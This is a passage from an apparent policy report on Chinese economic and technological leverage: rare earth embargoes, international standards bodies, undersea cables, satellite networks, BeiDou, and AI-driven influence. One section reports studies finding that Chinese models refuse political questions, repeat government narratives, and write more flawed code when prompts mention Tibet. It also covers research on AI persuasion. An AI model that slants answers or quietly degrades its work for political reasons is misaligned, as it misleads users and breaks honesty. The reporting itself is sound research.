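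### Pressure on Japan in 2010 and 2026

In September 2010 Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain after his boat collided with coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. Chinese rare earth shipments to Japan then stopped for about two months, although Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain, but China had also detained four Japanese citizens and cut off high-level talks, so it is hard to say how much the halt in shipments influenced the decision. Japan kept its claim to the islands, and in 2012 its government bought three of them from their private owner.

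The prices of some rare earths rose about tenfold by mid-2011. Manufacturers responded by using less, and smugglers moved thousands of tonnes out of China. Japan put $250 million into the Australian mining company Lynas, which opened a refinery in Malaysia. The IEA credits Japan's policies with cutting the country's total demand for rare earths to 30 per cent below the 2010 level, and China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

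But the shortage ended before most of the alternatives became profitable. Molycorp, an American company that had reopened the California mine MP Materials now owns, went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. Lynas survived with Japanese help, but did not produce separated dysprosium until 2025. China can therefore regain leverage by selling cheaply after a shortage, unless governments support its competitors for many years.

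China is putting pressure on Japan again. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which would allow Japanese forces to fight. China responded with export restrictions, among other measures. Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium raw materials in the first half of 2026, down 82 per cent, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reports that China's yttrium oxide exports to Japan fell from 887 tonnes to 18 in the first nine months of the year.

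In August China exported about 212 tonnes of finished magnets to Japan, 17 per cent less than a year earlier, while exports of rare earth compounds fell by 48 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026). The steeper fall in compounds hurts Japan's own magnet makers more than its car factories. The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026) suggests that China is choosing its targets to hurt Japan without provoking the United States.

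After a year of this, Takaichi has not retracted her remarks. The restrictions fall well short of a complete ban, so Japan's refusal doesn't prove that it could withstand one. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reports that in November a group of Japanese experts, including a former deputy head of the country's national security secretariat, warned that Japan might have to ration rare earths between companies and industries.

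### How long replacement would take

These are some of the larger projects outside China, with the start dates their owners have announced:

| Project | Product | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Lynas, Malaysia | Separated dysprosium and terbium | First output in 2025 |
| Alcoa and partners, Western Australia | 100 tonnes of gallium a year | Around the end of 2026 |
| Iluka, Western Australia | Separated rare earths | 2027 |
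| MP Materials, Texas | Expansion to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year | 2028 |
| Korea Zinc, South Korea | About 10 tonnes of germanium a year | 2028 |

New plants often open late and then need a year or two to reach full output, so 2029 or 2030 is a more realistic date for much of this supply. To prevent another bankruptcy like Molycorp's, the US government has guaranteed MP Materials a ten-year minimum price for neodymium and praseodymium, nearly double the market price when the deal was made.

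Gallium is an example of how a shortage might end. China exported 94 tonnes in 2022, the last full year before it required export licences. Suppose it had stopped all exports at the start of 2025, and that extra recycling and more careful use saved 20 tonnes in the first year and 30 tonnes in each later year. Suppose also that the Australian plant produces 50 tonnes in 2027 and 100 tonnes a year from 2028.

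| Year | Lost supply | Recycling and savings | New production | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 94 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 0 | 74 tonnes |
| 2026 | 94 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 0 | 64 tonnes |
| 2027 | 94 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 14 tonnes |
| 2028 | 94 tonnes | 30 tonnes | 100 tonnes | none |

The total gallium shortfall is 152 tonnes. Even at $1,500 a kilogram, a stockpile that large would cost about $230 million, less than the price of three F-35 fighters. China's leverage over gallium lasts only because other governments did not build such a stockpile earlier.

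Rare earths would take longer to replace because producing them and turning them into magnets requires refineries and factories as well as mines. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. It also estimates that China's October 2025 rules, if fully enforced, would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk. The investment is less than 1 per cent of that $6.5 trillion, although actual losses would probably be much smaller because the figure counts the full value of cars, aircraft and other products that depend on rare earths. A stockpile covering a year of imports would cost about $200 million to run. In February 2026 the United States announced a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals.

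Substitutes and smuggling would also help. BMW already makes electric motors without permanent magnets, though they tend to be heavier. After China banned antimony exports to the United States, American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose to more than 3,800 tonnes in five months, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Much of that antimony was probably Chinese. But smuggling is less dependable for dysprosium, because there are fewer sellers and China watches them more closely.

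### What an AI lead would add

China built this chokepoint without AI, but a lead in AI could strengthen its leverage by weakening the American response. In 2025 both countries could threaten each other, and one of the American threats was to restrict access to chip-design software. If China led in AI and no longer needed American chips or software, it would have less to lose from a long dispute.

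China could also use its control of minerals to protect a lead in AI. The October 2025 provisions on chips and military AI suggest that it might threaten to cut off all mineral exports if the United States tightened chip controls or sabotaged Chinese data centres. The threat would only need to work while the lead lasted. But a one-year stockpile would outlast a seven-month lead, and a cut-off would do little to slow AI companies that already had their chips.

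AI could help other countries find substitutes too. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus said it had used AI to design a rare-earth-free magnet in three months. Learning to make it cheaply in large quantities takes much longer, and the IEA considers moving from laboratory to factory a major hurdle for new mineral technologies. China could use better AI to make its refineries cheaper, which would make it even harder for foreign ones to compete.

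The largest effect might be on demand. If a humanoid robot needs 3 kilograms of magnets and rare earths make up 30 per cent of the magnets' weight, ten million robots a year would need 9,000 tonnes of rare earths. That is half the magnet capacity the IEA expects outside China in 2035. If AI led to very fast economic growth through robots, the United States and its allies would need far more magnets than they now plan to make, and China could slow their growth by refusing to sell them magnets.

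## Influence over international technical standards

Export controls work only on things China sells. Influence over technical standards might reach further, because it could affect products other countries make for themselves. A technical standard is a published specification that lets products from different companies work together, such as a Samsung phone and a Huawei network. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council in Washington, makes the strong claim "control the standards, control the future" in *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* (2025).

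### Who writes the standards

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency that manages radio frequencies and writes standards for telecom networks. Companies can submit proposals and argue for them, but only governments vote. Its study groups normally decide by consensus, so a few determined governments can stop a proposal.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical equipment. Each country has one member in each body. A new project generally needs the support of two-thirds of the committee members that vote, and four or five countries must promise to provide experts. The country that runs a committee's secretariat organises the work and influences the agenda, but has only one vote.

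Companies write mobile phone standards in 3GPP, a partnership of seven regional standards organisations, and the ITU later endorses them. 3GPP prefers consensus, but if a proposal goes to a formal technical vote, it needs 71 per cent to pass. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* limits each corporate group to 16 votes in a ballot, with no more than eight through any one regional organisation. Huawei therefore can't win a vote by registering dozens of subsidiaries, although separate Chinese companies can still vote together.

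### China's share of posts and proposals

| Body | Who votes | Chinese leadership |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | 194 governments | None of the five top elected posts (November 2026) |
| ISO | One national body per country | 90 committee secretariats, compared with 134 for Germany and 92 for the United States (March 2025) |
| 3GPP | Member companies | 5 of 18 chairs and 14 of 38 vice-chairs (November 2025) |

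The ISO figures come from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, and the 3GPP count uses 3GPP's own list of officials. That count leaves out one chair from Motorola Mobility, which the Chinese company Lenovo owns. Samsung holds what is probably the most important chair, in the radio network group, until March 2029. That group covers 70 to 80 per cent of 3GPP patents, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Produces First Chairperson for 3GPP Technical Plenary* (2025).

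Houlin Zhao, the last Chinese secretary-general of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), left at the end of 2022, although DFRLab wrote in 2025 that Chinese officials held top posts there. His American successor, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won a second term unopposed in November, according to Alexander's *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026). A Japanese official runs the ITU's standards bureau. China and the United States both won seats on the ITU's council and on the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies.

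China's position in ISO and IEC has grown much faster. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from USSC, a research centre in Sydney, found that China had become the most active participant and had between five and 17 times as many leadership positions as before. *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (Li, 2026) reports that China made 505 proposals to the two bodies in 2025, 16 per cent more than in 2024.

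The number of proposals that succeed matters more. In the five years to 2025, China made 1,740 proposals to ISO and IEC and led the writing of 1,183 published standards. These figures suggest that about two-thirds succeed, but the estimate is rough because standards take years to write and many of those published were proposed before this period. The count also weights all standards equally, although China's cover subjects from smart power grids to traditional medicine.

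3GPP has better data. These figures for 5G come from IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* (2023):

| Company | Contributions | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
| Nokia | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |
| Samsung | 16,464 | 3,548 | 22% |

Huawei's many submissions to 3GPP, the mobile standards body, include some good ideas. But Qualcomm's *Counting 3GPP contributions — even the “approved” kind — does not measure 5G leadership* (2022) argues that even the number of approved submissions is a poor measure of leadership, because 3GPP refines a few core concepts over time and doesn't just accept or reject papers. Qualcomm competes with Huawei for patent income, so it has a reason to argue this, though its description of the process seems fair. In other standards bodies, Chinese subsidies do seem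 to encourage companies to submit more proposals. Practitioners told Clingendael that the volume sometimes slows committees down.

### Income from patents

A company that gets its patented invention into a standard can charge everyone who follows the standard. LexisNexis' *2026 Global 5G Patent Ranking* (2026) uses data up to October 2024 and finds that Chinese companies own over 40 per cent of the patent families that their owners have declared relevant to 5G. The American, South Korean and European shares are each 15 to 20 per cent. Studies that check samples of declared patents usually find that well under half are essential to the standard.

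5G licensing is worth about $15 billion a year, according to LexisNexis (2026). If income were proportional to the number of declared patents, Chinese companies would receive about $6 billion, or 0.03 per cent of China's GDP. They receive much less. Huawei, which has more 5G patents than anyone else, earned about $630 million from all its licensing in 2024, while Qualcomm's licensing business earned about $5.6 billion.

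Patents also give China little power to keep foreign companies from using a standard. Companies that contribute to these standards normally promise to license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If Beijing ordered Huawei to break that promise, foreign phone makers would probably keep using the inventions and argue about payment in court. Chinese courts can affect how much companies pay for patents, though. In 2023 a court in Chongqing set worldwide royalty rates for Nokia's patents in a dispute with the Chinese phone maker OPPO, according to MLex (2026). British courts had started setting worldwide rates several years earlier.

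China may do better in 6G. A Chinese institute estimates that China has 40.3 per cent of 6G patent applications (Fan, 2025, *China world leader in 6G patent applications*). Nobody knows yet which of these applications will matter, because 3GPP has not written the 6G standard.

### Designs that favour one country's companies

Companies also compete to get their designs into standards because the winner has a head start in making the product. In 2016 Huawei wanted 5G to use polar codes, a way of correcting errors in radio signals, while Qualcomm preferred a rival method. 3GPP chose Qualcomm's method for data and polar codes for control signals, so each company had to support the other's method in its products.

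A standard could also make surveillance or state control easier, and this worries Western governments most. Huawei's plan for a new internet protocol is the best-known example.

### The "New IP" proposal

The internet protocol (IP) is the set of rules that computers use to address and send data to each other. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and a Chinese government research institute asked the ITU to start work on a replacement called "New IP". Huawei followed with a detailed proposal in January 2020, according to NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC*. Huawei argued that the existing protocol could not support future services such as holographic calls.

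The Internet Society (2020), a non-profit that promotes an open internet, warned that a new protocol would probably create several networks that could not work together, even though one of the proposal's main purposes was to connect different networks. The Financial Times reported that the design included a "shut up command" that would let a central part of the network cut off an address. Huawei denied that it had designed the protocol for state control.

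In July 2020 Huawei renamed the plan "Future Vertical Communication Networks" but kept the substance, according to the Internet Society. That November ETNO, which represents European telecom operators, rejected it under both names. In December the two ITU study groups responsible refused to take it on as new work and halted discussion of it until at least March 2022. RIPE's *Status update ITU discussions* explains that the ITU's next work plan excluded questions that lacked consensus.

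DFRLab thinks the idea "lingers" in the study groups and could return. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that governments argued again about the ITU's role in the internet before its conference in Doha last month, and that the closing announcement doesn't explain how they settled the dispute. Alexander, a former US official who worked on internet governance, thinks the open battles are fading. New IP failed even though a Chinese official led the ITU at the time, which suggests that holding the top post doesn't give a country much influence when the members disagree.

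### Facial recognition and AI

China has had more success with narrower proposals. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. ZTE and China Mobile had already won approval for a smart street light standard that June. That standard allows for video cameras on lamp posts, but cities don't have to install them.

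The concern is that poorer countries, which have few experts of their own, will copy such standards into law. That could make intrusive systems seem normal and help Chinese suppliers win contracts. But autocracies facing unrest were already buying Chinese facial recognition, as Beraja and colleagues found, so this demand did not depend on ITU standards.

The main committee setting standards for AI in general is a joint committee of ISO and IEC. It first met in Beijing in 2018, but an American organisation runs its secretariat. In 2024 the committee published a standard on how to structure systems that store and reason with knowledge. China led the writing of that standard, but companies can follow it without buying anything Chinese.

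### A Chinese-led organisation for AI

China has also created its own AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and sits outside the UN system. Caixin Global (2026) links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

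Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, according to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries were founding members. The United States and most of its allies have not joined.

The organisation is still being set up, and its stated focus is practical cooperation and training for developing countries. It might eventually help China gather support in older bodies. If all 38 members voted together at the ITU, they would have about a fifth of the votes, possibly enough to block a consensus but far too few to impose one.

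### Whether standards give control

Most international technical standards are voluntary, but the Heritage Foundation's *Countering China’s Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* argues that they still greatly influence what countries adopt. World Trade Organization rules add to this influence by requiring governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A government can still refuse a standard that it considers ineffective or a threat to its security.

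Rival standards can also coexist for years. *From 2G TO 3G* describes a second partnership, 3GPP2, in which North American and Asian companies developed a competing family of 3G standards. China also had its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, which 3GPP adopted, according to *Exploring the Complicated Relationship Between Patents and Standards* (2021). China Mobile built a huge network with it. Despite the international approval, operators abroad showed almost no interest, because other 3G equipment was more mature and came with a wider choice of phones.

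A standard is very hard to displace once people have built it into their equipment. Engineers published IPv6, the successor to today's most common internet protocol, in the 1990s, but only around half of Google's users have it now. China is trying to make its standards the default in countries that have not yet settled on a system. By September 2019 it had signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions. Clingendael expects countries that adopt Chinese standards to become more dependent on Chinese technology and more likely to support China in international bodies.

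A country can rely on a Chinese-designed standard without depending on China, because China can't withdraw a standard once it is published, just as it can't withdraw an AI model that others have downloaded. China's leverage would come from the company that supplies the equipment and updates, and a well-written standard makes that company easier to replace.

A weakness hidden in a standard would be more dangerous. In 2006 the US government standardised a method of generating random numbers for encryption. Researchers showed the next year that whoever had chosen its constants could have kept a secret key to predict the output. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strongly suggested that the National Security Agency had done this, and the government later withdrew the method. China could try something similar. This would let Beijing spy on users but not dictate their policies, and anyone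 could examine the published design for flaws.

### What an AI lead would change

With a frontier lead, Chinese companies could write better proposals and find more flaws in their rivals' proposals. This would help most where engineers judge proposals on their merits. It wouldn't persuade governments that oppose Beijing for political reasons. An international standard also often takes about three years to write, so a seven-month lead would end long before most standards were finished.

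A deployment lead would probably matter more, because widely used products can become standards without a vote. JPMorganChase says China hopes to gain influence over standards, among other things, by supplying infrastructure to developing countries. The two analysts who wrote in the Daily Caller expect Chinese AI platforms to favour other Chinese products, such as farm drones and robotaxis, until China controls AI as the United States has controlled the internet.

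Setting a technical standard does not necessarily keep rivals out. American companies shaped much of the internet, yet China blocked many of them and built its own large internet companies using the same basic protocols. In AI, OpenAI's early lead made its format for sending requests to a model a common default. DeepSeek accepts requests in that format, so customers can switch from OpenAI to DeepSeek by changing a few lines of code. A Chinese default might be just as easy for American companies to copy, unless China kept important parts secret.

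### One system or two

Two partly separate technical systems look more likely than a single Chinese one used worldwide. Huawei's AI chips use different software from Nvidia's, and in 2024 Huawei released a phone operating system that can't run Android apps. American restrictions push China further toward a separate system. ITIF (2021) also warned that governments could fragment global standards by trying to steer them more tightly.

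The split would probably go furthest in chips, cloud services and AI models, where security worries are greatest and each side has its own suppliers. Companies have a stronger reason to cooperate on radio standards, because phone makers want to sell the same handset everywhere. This is partly why the rival families of 3G standards gave way to a single main standard for 4G. People in Kenya might then use one mobile network to reach both Chinese and American AI services.

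If technical standards split completely into two systems, China might set most of the rules in one, but the United States, Japan and much of Europe would be in the other. The two sides are still writing the 6G standards together in 3GPP, and companies expect to start selling 6G around 2030.

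## Undersea cables, satellites and control of information

Chinese military writers say a country has to win control of information early in a war, and some American analysts fear AI could give China "information dominance" in peacetime too. The phrase covers four abilities: reading other countries' messages, cutting their connections, running services they depend on, and shaping what their people are told. China is better placed to do some of these than others, and AI would not help equally with all of them.

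### Who builds the cables

Undersea fibre-optic cables carry over 99 per cent of the data that travels between continents, as the research company TeleGeography told Congress in November 2025. Four companies install nearly all of them: SubCom of the United States, Alcatel Submarine Networks of France, NEC of Japan and China's HMN Technologies, formerly Huawei Marine Networks. CSIS's *Safeguarding Subsea Cables* puts HMN's market share in 2021 at 11 per cent and its three competitors' combined share at 87 per cent. Recorded Future's *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* reports that HMN delivered 7 of the 53 cable systems that the four companies completed between 2020 and 2024.

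Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, calls HMN the fastest-growing cable builder of the past decade (Hsu (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). TeleGeography finds that HMN's share has declined and that most of its future cables are short and regional. Both could be true, since HMN grew quickly before American pressure took effect.

HMN has lost several projects because of that pressure. It lost the contract for SeaMeWe-6, a 19,000-kilometre cable, after Washington warned that it would ban American companies from buying capacity, according to Light Reading's *US hardball drove Chinese vendor from huge cable project*. China Mobile and China Telecom, which were paying for 20 per cent of the cable, then left the project. In 2021 a World Bank-led project to connect three Pacific island states awarded no contract after the United States warned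 about HMN's bid (Reuters' *World Bank-backed Pacific undersea cable project ditched*). The backers of MViSTA, a $400 million cable between Vietnam, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, barred Chinese bidders from the start and chose a route that avoids waters Beijing claims, according to *US-backed SEA data cable to pick NEC or Alcatel as supplier* (2026).

American companies have suffered too. An industry-funded study by Analysys Mason (2026) estimates that they lost between $500 million and $1 billion on three cables they wholly or partly abandoned when the US government refused permits. China has also withheld permits in the South China Sea, so Google and Meta routed two cables through the Java Sea instead.

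Chinese companies keep building cables where they can. HMN's PEACE cable has linked Asia, Africa and Europe since 2022 (Nikkei, *China's subsea cable drive defies U.S. sanctions*), and China Unicom launched a cable link between Hong Kong and Cambodia in July (Chen, 2026, *Chinese firm launches Hong Kong-Cambodia cable link as mainland leverages city*).

### Reading the traffic

A state can copy a cable's traffic where the cable comes ashore, or perhaps through hidden functions in equipment that one of its companies supplied. It can also tap a cable at sea. In the 1970s, American submarines attached recorders to a Soviet naval cable in Operation Ivy Bells, which China Focus' *Narrow but Not Peripheral* cites as a precedent. TeleGeography does not have the data to judge whether HMN's equipment was ever a serious threat.

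Encryption limits what a spy can learn by tapping a cable. When someone in Nairobi logs in to a bank, the phone and the bank set up a key that the cable operator doesn't have, so anyone copying the traffic gets scrambled data. The spy can still see which computers are communicating, when, and how much they send. Most web browsing is now encrypted this way, but many ordinary phone calls and text messages aren't encrypted all the way from sender to receiver, which is one reason for spies to break into telecom companies instead. China could also store scrambled data in the hope that a future quantum computer will unlock it. Browsers and websites have started switching to encryption that should resist such computers.

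AI would help most with the messages China can read. Intelligence agencies have long collected far more than their linguists could get through. Suppose China intercepts a million messages a day, each 200 words long. That is about 270 million tokens, so at $1 per million tokens a model could translate and summarise each day's messages for about $270. A cheap model is good enough for this, so neither China nor its rivals need a lead in AI to do it. A frontier lead would matter more for finding flaws in encryption software, at least until someone repaired them.

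### Cutting cables

Taiwan has 14 international undersea cables and 10 that connect its own islands. In February 2023, two Chinese vessels broke both main cables to Matsu within six days. Matsu is a group of small Taiwanese islands near the Chinese coast, and its 14,000 residents had slow internet for more than 50 days because the backup radio link could carry only about a quarter of normal demand.

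Hsu thinks this can't have been a coincidence. Tong is more cautious, noting in *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (2026) that no public evidence establishes that Beijing ordered it. Later cases have ended differently. In February 2025 Taiwan detained the Hong Tai 58, a Togo-flagged ship with a Chinese crew, after a cable to the Penghu islands broke (Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan detains China-linked cargo ship over severed undersea cable* (2025)). Its captain received a three-year prison sentence. Prosecutors dropped the case against the captain of a Chinese barge that damaged another cable in March 2026 because they had too little evidence (Focus Taiwan's *Chinese barge captain not prosecuted over Dongyin subsea cable damage* (2026)).

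The Baltic cases are just as hard to judge. In November 2024 the Chinese ship Yi Peng 3 dragged its anchor for over 160 kilometres and broke two cables. Hsu repeats a report that Russian intelligence had told the captain to do it, but Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether the damage was deliberate. An anchor can drag that far by accident, as in 2008, when an oil tanker off Sicily dragged one for 300 kilometres and damaged six cables. Ships and fishing gear cause most of the world's roughly 200 cable faults a year.

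There are stronger signs that China is preparing to cut cables in a war. Chinese engineers have designed a cutting device that works 4,000 metres down. The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, citing a Japanese newspaper, reports that the US-Taiwanese company ingeniSPACE used ship-tracking data to follow at least four Chinese survey ships around Taiwan from May onwards. The ships repeatedly slowed, stopped or turned above international cable routes. They may have had scientific reasons for this, though a Taiwanese official said the analysis matched what the authorities knew.

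The damage from a cut cable depends on what other connections a place has. If Taiwan's 14 international cables all had the same capacity and were each 40 per cent full, six could carry all the traffic, so Taiwan could lose eight before connections slowed down. An earthquake in 2006 broke eight of eleven cables near the island and disrupted communications for weeks. The United States has 96 cables on two oceans. To isolate the country, China would have to cut dozens of them, many far from Chinese ships. Small islands are much more vulnerable. When a volcanic eruption broke Tonga's cable, the country's cash machines stopped working.

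Repairs are slow even in peacetime. On average, a ship starts work about six weeks after a fault, mostly because of permit delays. In 2023, repairs to five Vietnamese cables took several weeks because China required permits for the repair ships. TeleGeography counts 62 ships that lay or repair cables, while Recorded Future counts about 80. A hundred cuts in one week would equal half a year of normal faults, and no repair crew would want to work in a war zone. Janes reports that CSIS also warns China could withhold its own repair ships during a conflict. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (Mok 2026) calls for democracies to invest together in hardened cables.

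China could therefore do a lot of damage around Taiwan and to small island states by cutting cables, and it could do most of this by dragging ships' anchors across them. AI might help it choose which cables to cut. But cutting cables is a poor way to keep control of another country, because the victim finds other routes for its traffic and China's own trade uses many of the same cables.

### Satellite internet

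Satellites are a useful backup, but they can't replace cables. TeleGeography estimates that sending data by satellite costs about 2,800 times as much as sending it by cable. Satellite internet matters most to armies, ships and people in places without good networks. The American company SpaceX dominates it with Starlink.

China is building two rivals, the state-owned Guowang and Qianfan, which is run by a company backed by the city of Shanghai. The figures for Guowang are estimates. According to Xinhua, China launched its 29th group of state internet satellites on 9 November and its 30th on 20 November (Xinhua's *China launches new internet satellite group* (2026)). The groups launched in 2025 averaged about eight satellites each.

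| Network | Satellites in orbit | Recent launches per year | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | more than 9,000 (end of 2025) | about 3,000 | tens of thousands |
| Guowang | about 240 (November 2026) | about 120 | about 13,000 |
| Qianfan | 248 (September 2026) | about 170 | 10,000 or more by 2030 |

China's Qianfan satellite network is behind schedule. People.cn's *Wie China die Kosten seiner Qianfan-Satelliten um über 96 Prozent senkte* (2026) gave a target of 324 satellites by July, but it had 238 early that month (快科技's *中国版星链两天两发 千帆星座在轨卫星总量突破238颗* (2026)) and 248 in mid-September (InternetUA's *Китай вивів на орбіту 10 інтернет-супутників свого конкурента Starlink* (2026)). Its operator has raised about $1 billion and wants 10,000 satellites by 2030, according to Loynds's *Starlink's Chinese Rival Wants To Launch 10,000 Satellites By 2030* (2026). To reach that target, it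 would have to launch about 2,300 a year, nearly 14 times its recent rate.

China needs more rockets, preferably reusable ones, to expand Qianfan. The satellites are probably not the main constraint, since each now costs only about 10 million yuan ($1.4 million). China recovered the first stage of an orbital rocket for the first time this year, about a decade after SpaceX. AI could speed up rocket design, but China would still have to build and fly the rockets.

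Satellite internet can give its owner leverage over its users. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet, and Elon Musk refused. Beijing could likewise refuse an army that relied on Qianfan, a Chinese satellite network. For now most countries that buy Qianfan's service could switch to Starlink, and a government that distrusts both might use them side by side.

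### BeiDou

China already has a navigation system as good as the American Global Positioning System (GPS). It finished the system, called BeiDou, in 2020. China promises positions accurate to 10 metres worldwide and 5 metres in the Asia-Pacific, and users often get better accuracy. BeiDou also supplies precise time to power grids and phone networks, relays distress signals and, unlike GPS, carries short text messages. In 2023 an official American advisory board judged GPS substantially inferior to BeiDou.

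Chinese officials say that more than 140 countries use BeiDou products. This figure sounds more impressive than it is, because nearly every new smartphone can receive BeiDou along with GPS, Europe's Galileo and Russia's GLONASS. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. For satellite $i$ at position $s_i$, a receiver at position $x$ measures

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,\delta,$$

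where $\rho_i$ is the apparent distance, $c$ is the speed of light and $\delta$ is the error of the receiver's own clock. The receiver has four unknowns, three for its position and one for its clock, so it needs four satellites. A phone under an open sky can usually see more than four from each system. If China switched BeiDou off, the phone would carry on with the others and its owner might not notice.

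Ordinary BeiDou receivers only receive signals, so China can't use them to track people, although BeiDou's text service does reveal where its users are. Equipment that receives only BeiDou depends on China, as do weapons that rely on its encrypted military signal, to which Pakistan reportedly has access. China would have considerable leverage over an army with such weapons. AI has almost no bearing on this.

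### Censorship and slant in Chinese models

An AI model can influence people without anyone running a campaign, because its makers decide how it answers. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's model 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3 per cent. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models.

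Whether censorship survives when others adapt a model depends on where the censorship is. DeepSeek's app has a filter that deletes some answers as they appear, but the filter isn't part of the model that people download. The model itself has also learned to refuse questions or repeat official positions, and this behavior remains in the downloaded copy. *R1dacted* (Naseh et al., 2025) found that some of this learned censorship carried over to smaller models trained on DeepSeek's answers.

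A company that wants to remove the censorship can do so fairly easily. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 with about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics, and reported that the new version answered questions on them freely and was about as good at reasoning as before. But a developer in Jakarta who builds a farming assistant on a Chinese model has little reason to do this, so slant could spread widely because developers don't bother to remove it.

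Some of the slant may also be hard to notice. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental result of political training.

AI assistants that favour one side of an issue can change users' opinions. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side moved towards that side in their writing and in a survey afterwards. Nobody has shown a comparable effect from Chinese models on views of China. Such an effect is most plausible on subjects where people have no firm opinion, such as the status of Xinjiang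 for many readers in Brazil. A government whose own territory is in dispute with China would be harder to persuade.

### Influence campaigns

Chinese influence campaigns have produced a lot of material that very few people have seen. Google removed more than 50,000 instances of activity by one pro-China network in 2022. Most of the network's YouTube channels had no subscribers, and over 80 per cent of its videos had fewer than 100 views.

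AI makes such material cheaper and more convincing. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested claims from real foreign propaganda on more than 8,000 Americans. About 24 per cent agreed with the claims without reading anything, 47 per cent after reading the original propaganda and 44 per cent after reading an article by GPT-3, a model from 2020. At that rate, a campaign video with 100 real viewers would persuade about 20 of them. Making more videos would persuade more people only if people watched them.

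Tailoring political messages to each person seems to help less than many people expect. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. A model with ten times as much training compute was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, but this also worked on small open models, so a lead in frontier AI would not give China a monopoly on the technique. The study also paid its participants, whereas a real campaign would first have to get strangers to talk to its chatbot.

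China is interested in using AI to influence public opinion abroad. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described internal documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which outline a system that profiles individuals and writes posts to suit them. The company had collected data on 117 members of the US Congress. No one has published a measurement of the system's effect. Before Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, Microsoft found a group linked to Beijing spreading fake AI-generated audio and video. The candidate Beijing most opposed, Lai Ching-te, won, though he might have won by more without the interference.

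Controlling a popular platform would give China a large foreign audience. Finkelstein and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok, Instagram and YouTube for subjects such as Tibet and Tiananmen. A smaller share of the videos they found was critical of China on TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance developed, than on the other two. Heavy TikTok users also had a better opinion of China's human rights record, but people who already liked China may have used TikTok more. A Chinese chatbot with a billion foreign users would have similar reach and would be harder for outsiders to check, because every user gets different answers. Governments could still block it, as India did with TikTok in 2020, when the app had about 200 million users there.

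### What the same powers have done for the United States

The United States has more of all this than China does. TeleGeography estimates that nearly 80 per cent of intercontinental communications pass through or end in the United States, down from 97 per cent in 2005. American companies also run the largest satellite network and the most popular search engine, and the US government runs GPS. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, which helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo.

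These advantages have made the United States very well informed, but they haven't let it dictate to other countries. China blocks Google and Facebook and built its own navigation system. Even states that used American networks could refuse American demands. In early 2003 the National Security Agency asked its British counterpart to help it spy on six undecided members of the UN Security Council, including Angola, Chile and Guinea, before a vote on invading Iraq. The United States still couldn't get enough votes, and withdrew the resolution.

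## Cyber access to foreign critical infrastructure

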